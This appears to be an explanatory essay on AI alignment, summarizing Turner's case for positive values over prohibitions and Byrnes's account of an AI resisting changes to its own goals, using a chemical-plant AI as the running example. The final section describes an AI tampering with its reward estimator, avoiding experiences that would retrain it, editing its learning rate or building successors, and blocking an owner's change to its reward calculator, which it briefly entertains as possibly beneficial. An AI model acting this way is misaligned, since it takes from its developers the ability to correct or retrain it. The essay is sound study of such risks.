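Some researchers hope to find goals precise enough to leave no room for interpretation. Byrnes says this isn't obviously doomed. But he knows of no concept that is precise in every future the AI might bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other AIs. He offers no solution to the dilemma.

### Not killing people and protecting them

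*Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* is about what would happen if training did give an AI a strong aversion to killing. Turner expects the aversion to stay simple while the AI's other values develop.

A baby that likes juice first learns to drink it when it is right there, then to turn towards it, and later to walk to it from another room. Each new skill leads to more juice, which strengthens the desire and teaches the baby to plan. An aversion to killing doesn't grow this way. It stops the AI when the AI is about to kill someone, but it doesn't then lead the AI into new situations that could strengthen the aversion.

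Meanwhile the AI's other goals become more sophisticated, and some of them would be easier to achieve without the prohibition. These goals might lead the AI to favor a plan that removes the prohibition, worded so that killing never comes up and the prohibition is never triggered. Turner therefore recommends teaching an AI to protect and help people. Byrnes similarly worries in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI's desires about future results will eventually crowd out virtues such as honesty.

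A commenter suggested that the real difference is how much the AI's choices affect the reward. An AI that is nowhere near killing anyone gets the same result whatever it does, so it learns nothing about killing. Similarly, a baby that always carried juice, or lived in a desert with none, would learn nothing about juice. If an AI could easily kill people by accident, it might develop an aversion to killing as sophisticated as a taste for juice. The chemical plant may be such a setting, since every work order affects the risk. Turner accepted part of this but still felt there was a difference, and had trouble saying what it was.

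Another commenter pointed out that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which action is best, so giving 0 for an inspection and −0.4 for a deferral leads to the same choice as giving 0.4 and 0. Turner replied that this is true of a perfect optimizer, but that an AI still in training may learn different habits from rewards than from penalties. The commenter also noted that the two schemes differ if the AI can influence which choices it faces, because an AI that can only lose reward has a reason to avoid the choice, while one that can gain reward has a reason to seek it out.

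Positive values have a serious drawback. An AI that gets a reward for every worker it rescues has a reason to let workers get into danger. Even an AI that only wants everyone alive might lock the staff in a safe building. A prohibition on killing gives an AI no reason to do either. Turner's case for positive values rests on intuition, as Turner acknowledges in the post, and no experiment has compared the two approaches. It would be reasonable to teach the plant's AI both to value well-maintained equipment and to refuse orders that are likely to kill someone.

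### An AI that changes its own calculator

An AI may interfere with its own training. If it wants a lower number from the estimator, it can alter the estimator. If it has some other goal, it has a reason to stop the calculator from changing that goal, because a future version of itself that wants something else won't pursue the current goal.

Byrnes compares this to a man who has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament and turns down a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The drug might well make him happier, but he would stop campaigning.

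The least drastic method is to avoid certain experiences, as Byrnes does by never smoking. The plant's AI learns the estimator's mistake only by deferring inspections of the misjudged valves, so if it foresees the effect, it could keep its dislike of deferrals by never deferring one of those inspections. A more capable AI could also edit its own learning rate, build a successor that learns differently, or install a way to review each change to its desires and undo it.

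Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not a certainty. People often welcome changes in what they want and see this as growing wiser, though he admits that we may be rationalizing something we can't prevent. An AI could have other desires that make it accept correction, including a desire to be corrected.

Whether developers should welcome the tendency depends on what the AI wants when it starts to resist. Suppose a new owner wants to replace the plant's calculator with one that rewards only earnings. An AI that cares about the crew would have a reason to block the change, and the crew might be safer if it succeeded. But an AI with a mistaken idea of safety, such as keeping the crew locked in, would have the same reason to block a repair. The company can prevent direct edits by putting the calculator on a computer that the AI can't reach, but it is much harder to prevent the AI from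 avoiding experiences that would change its mind.
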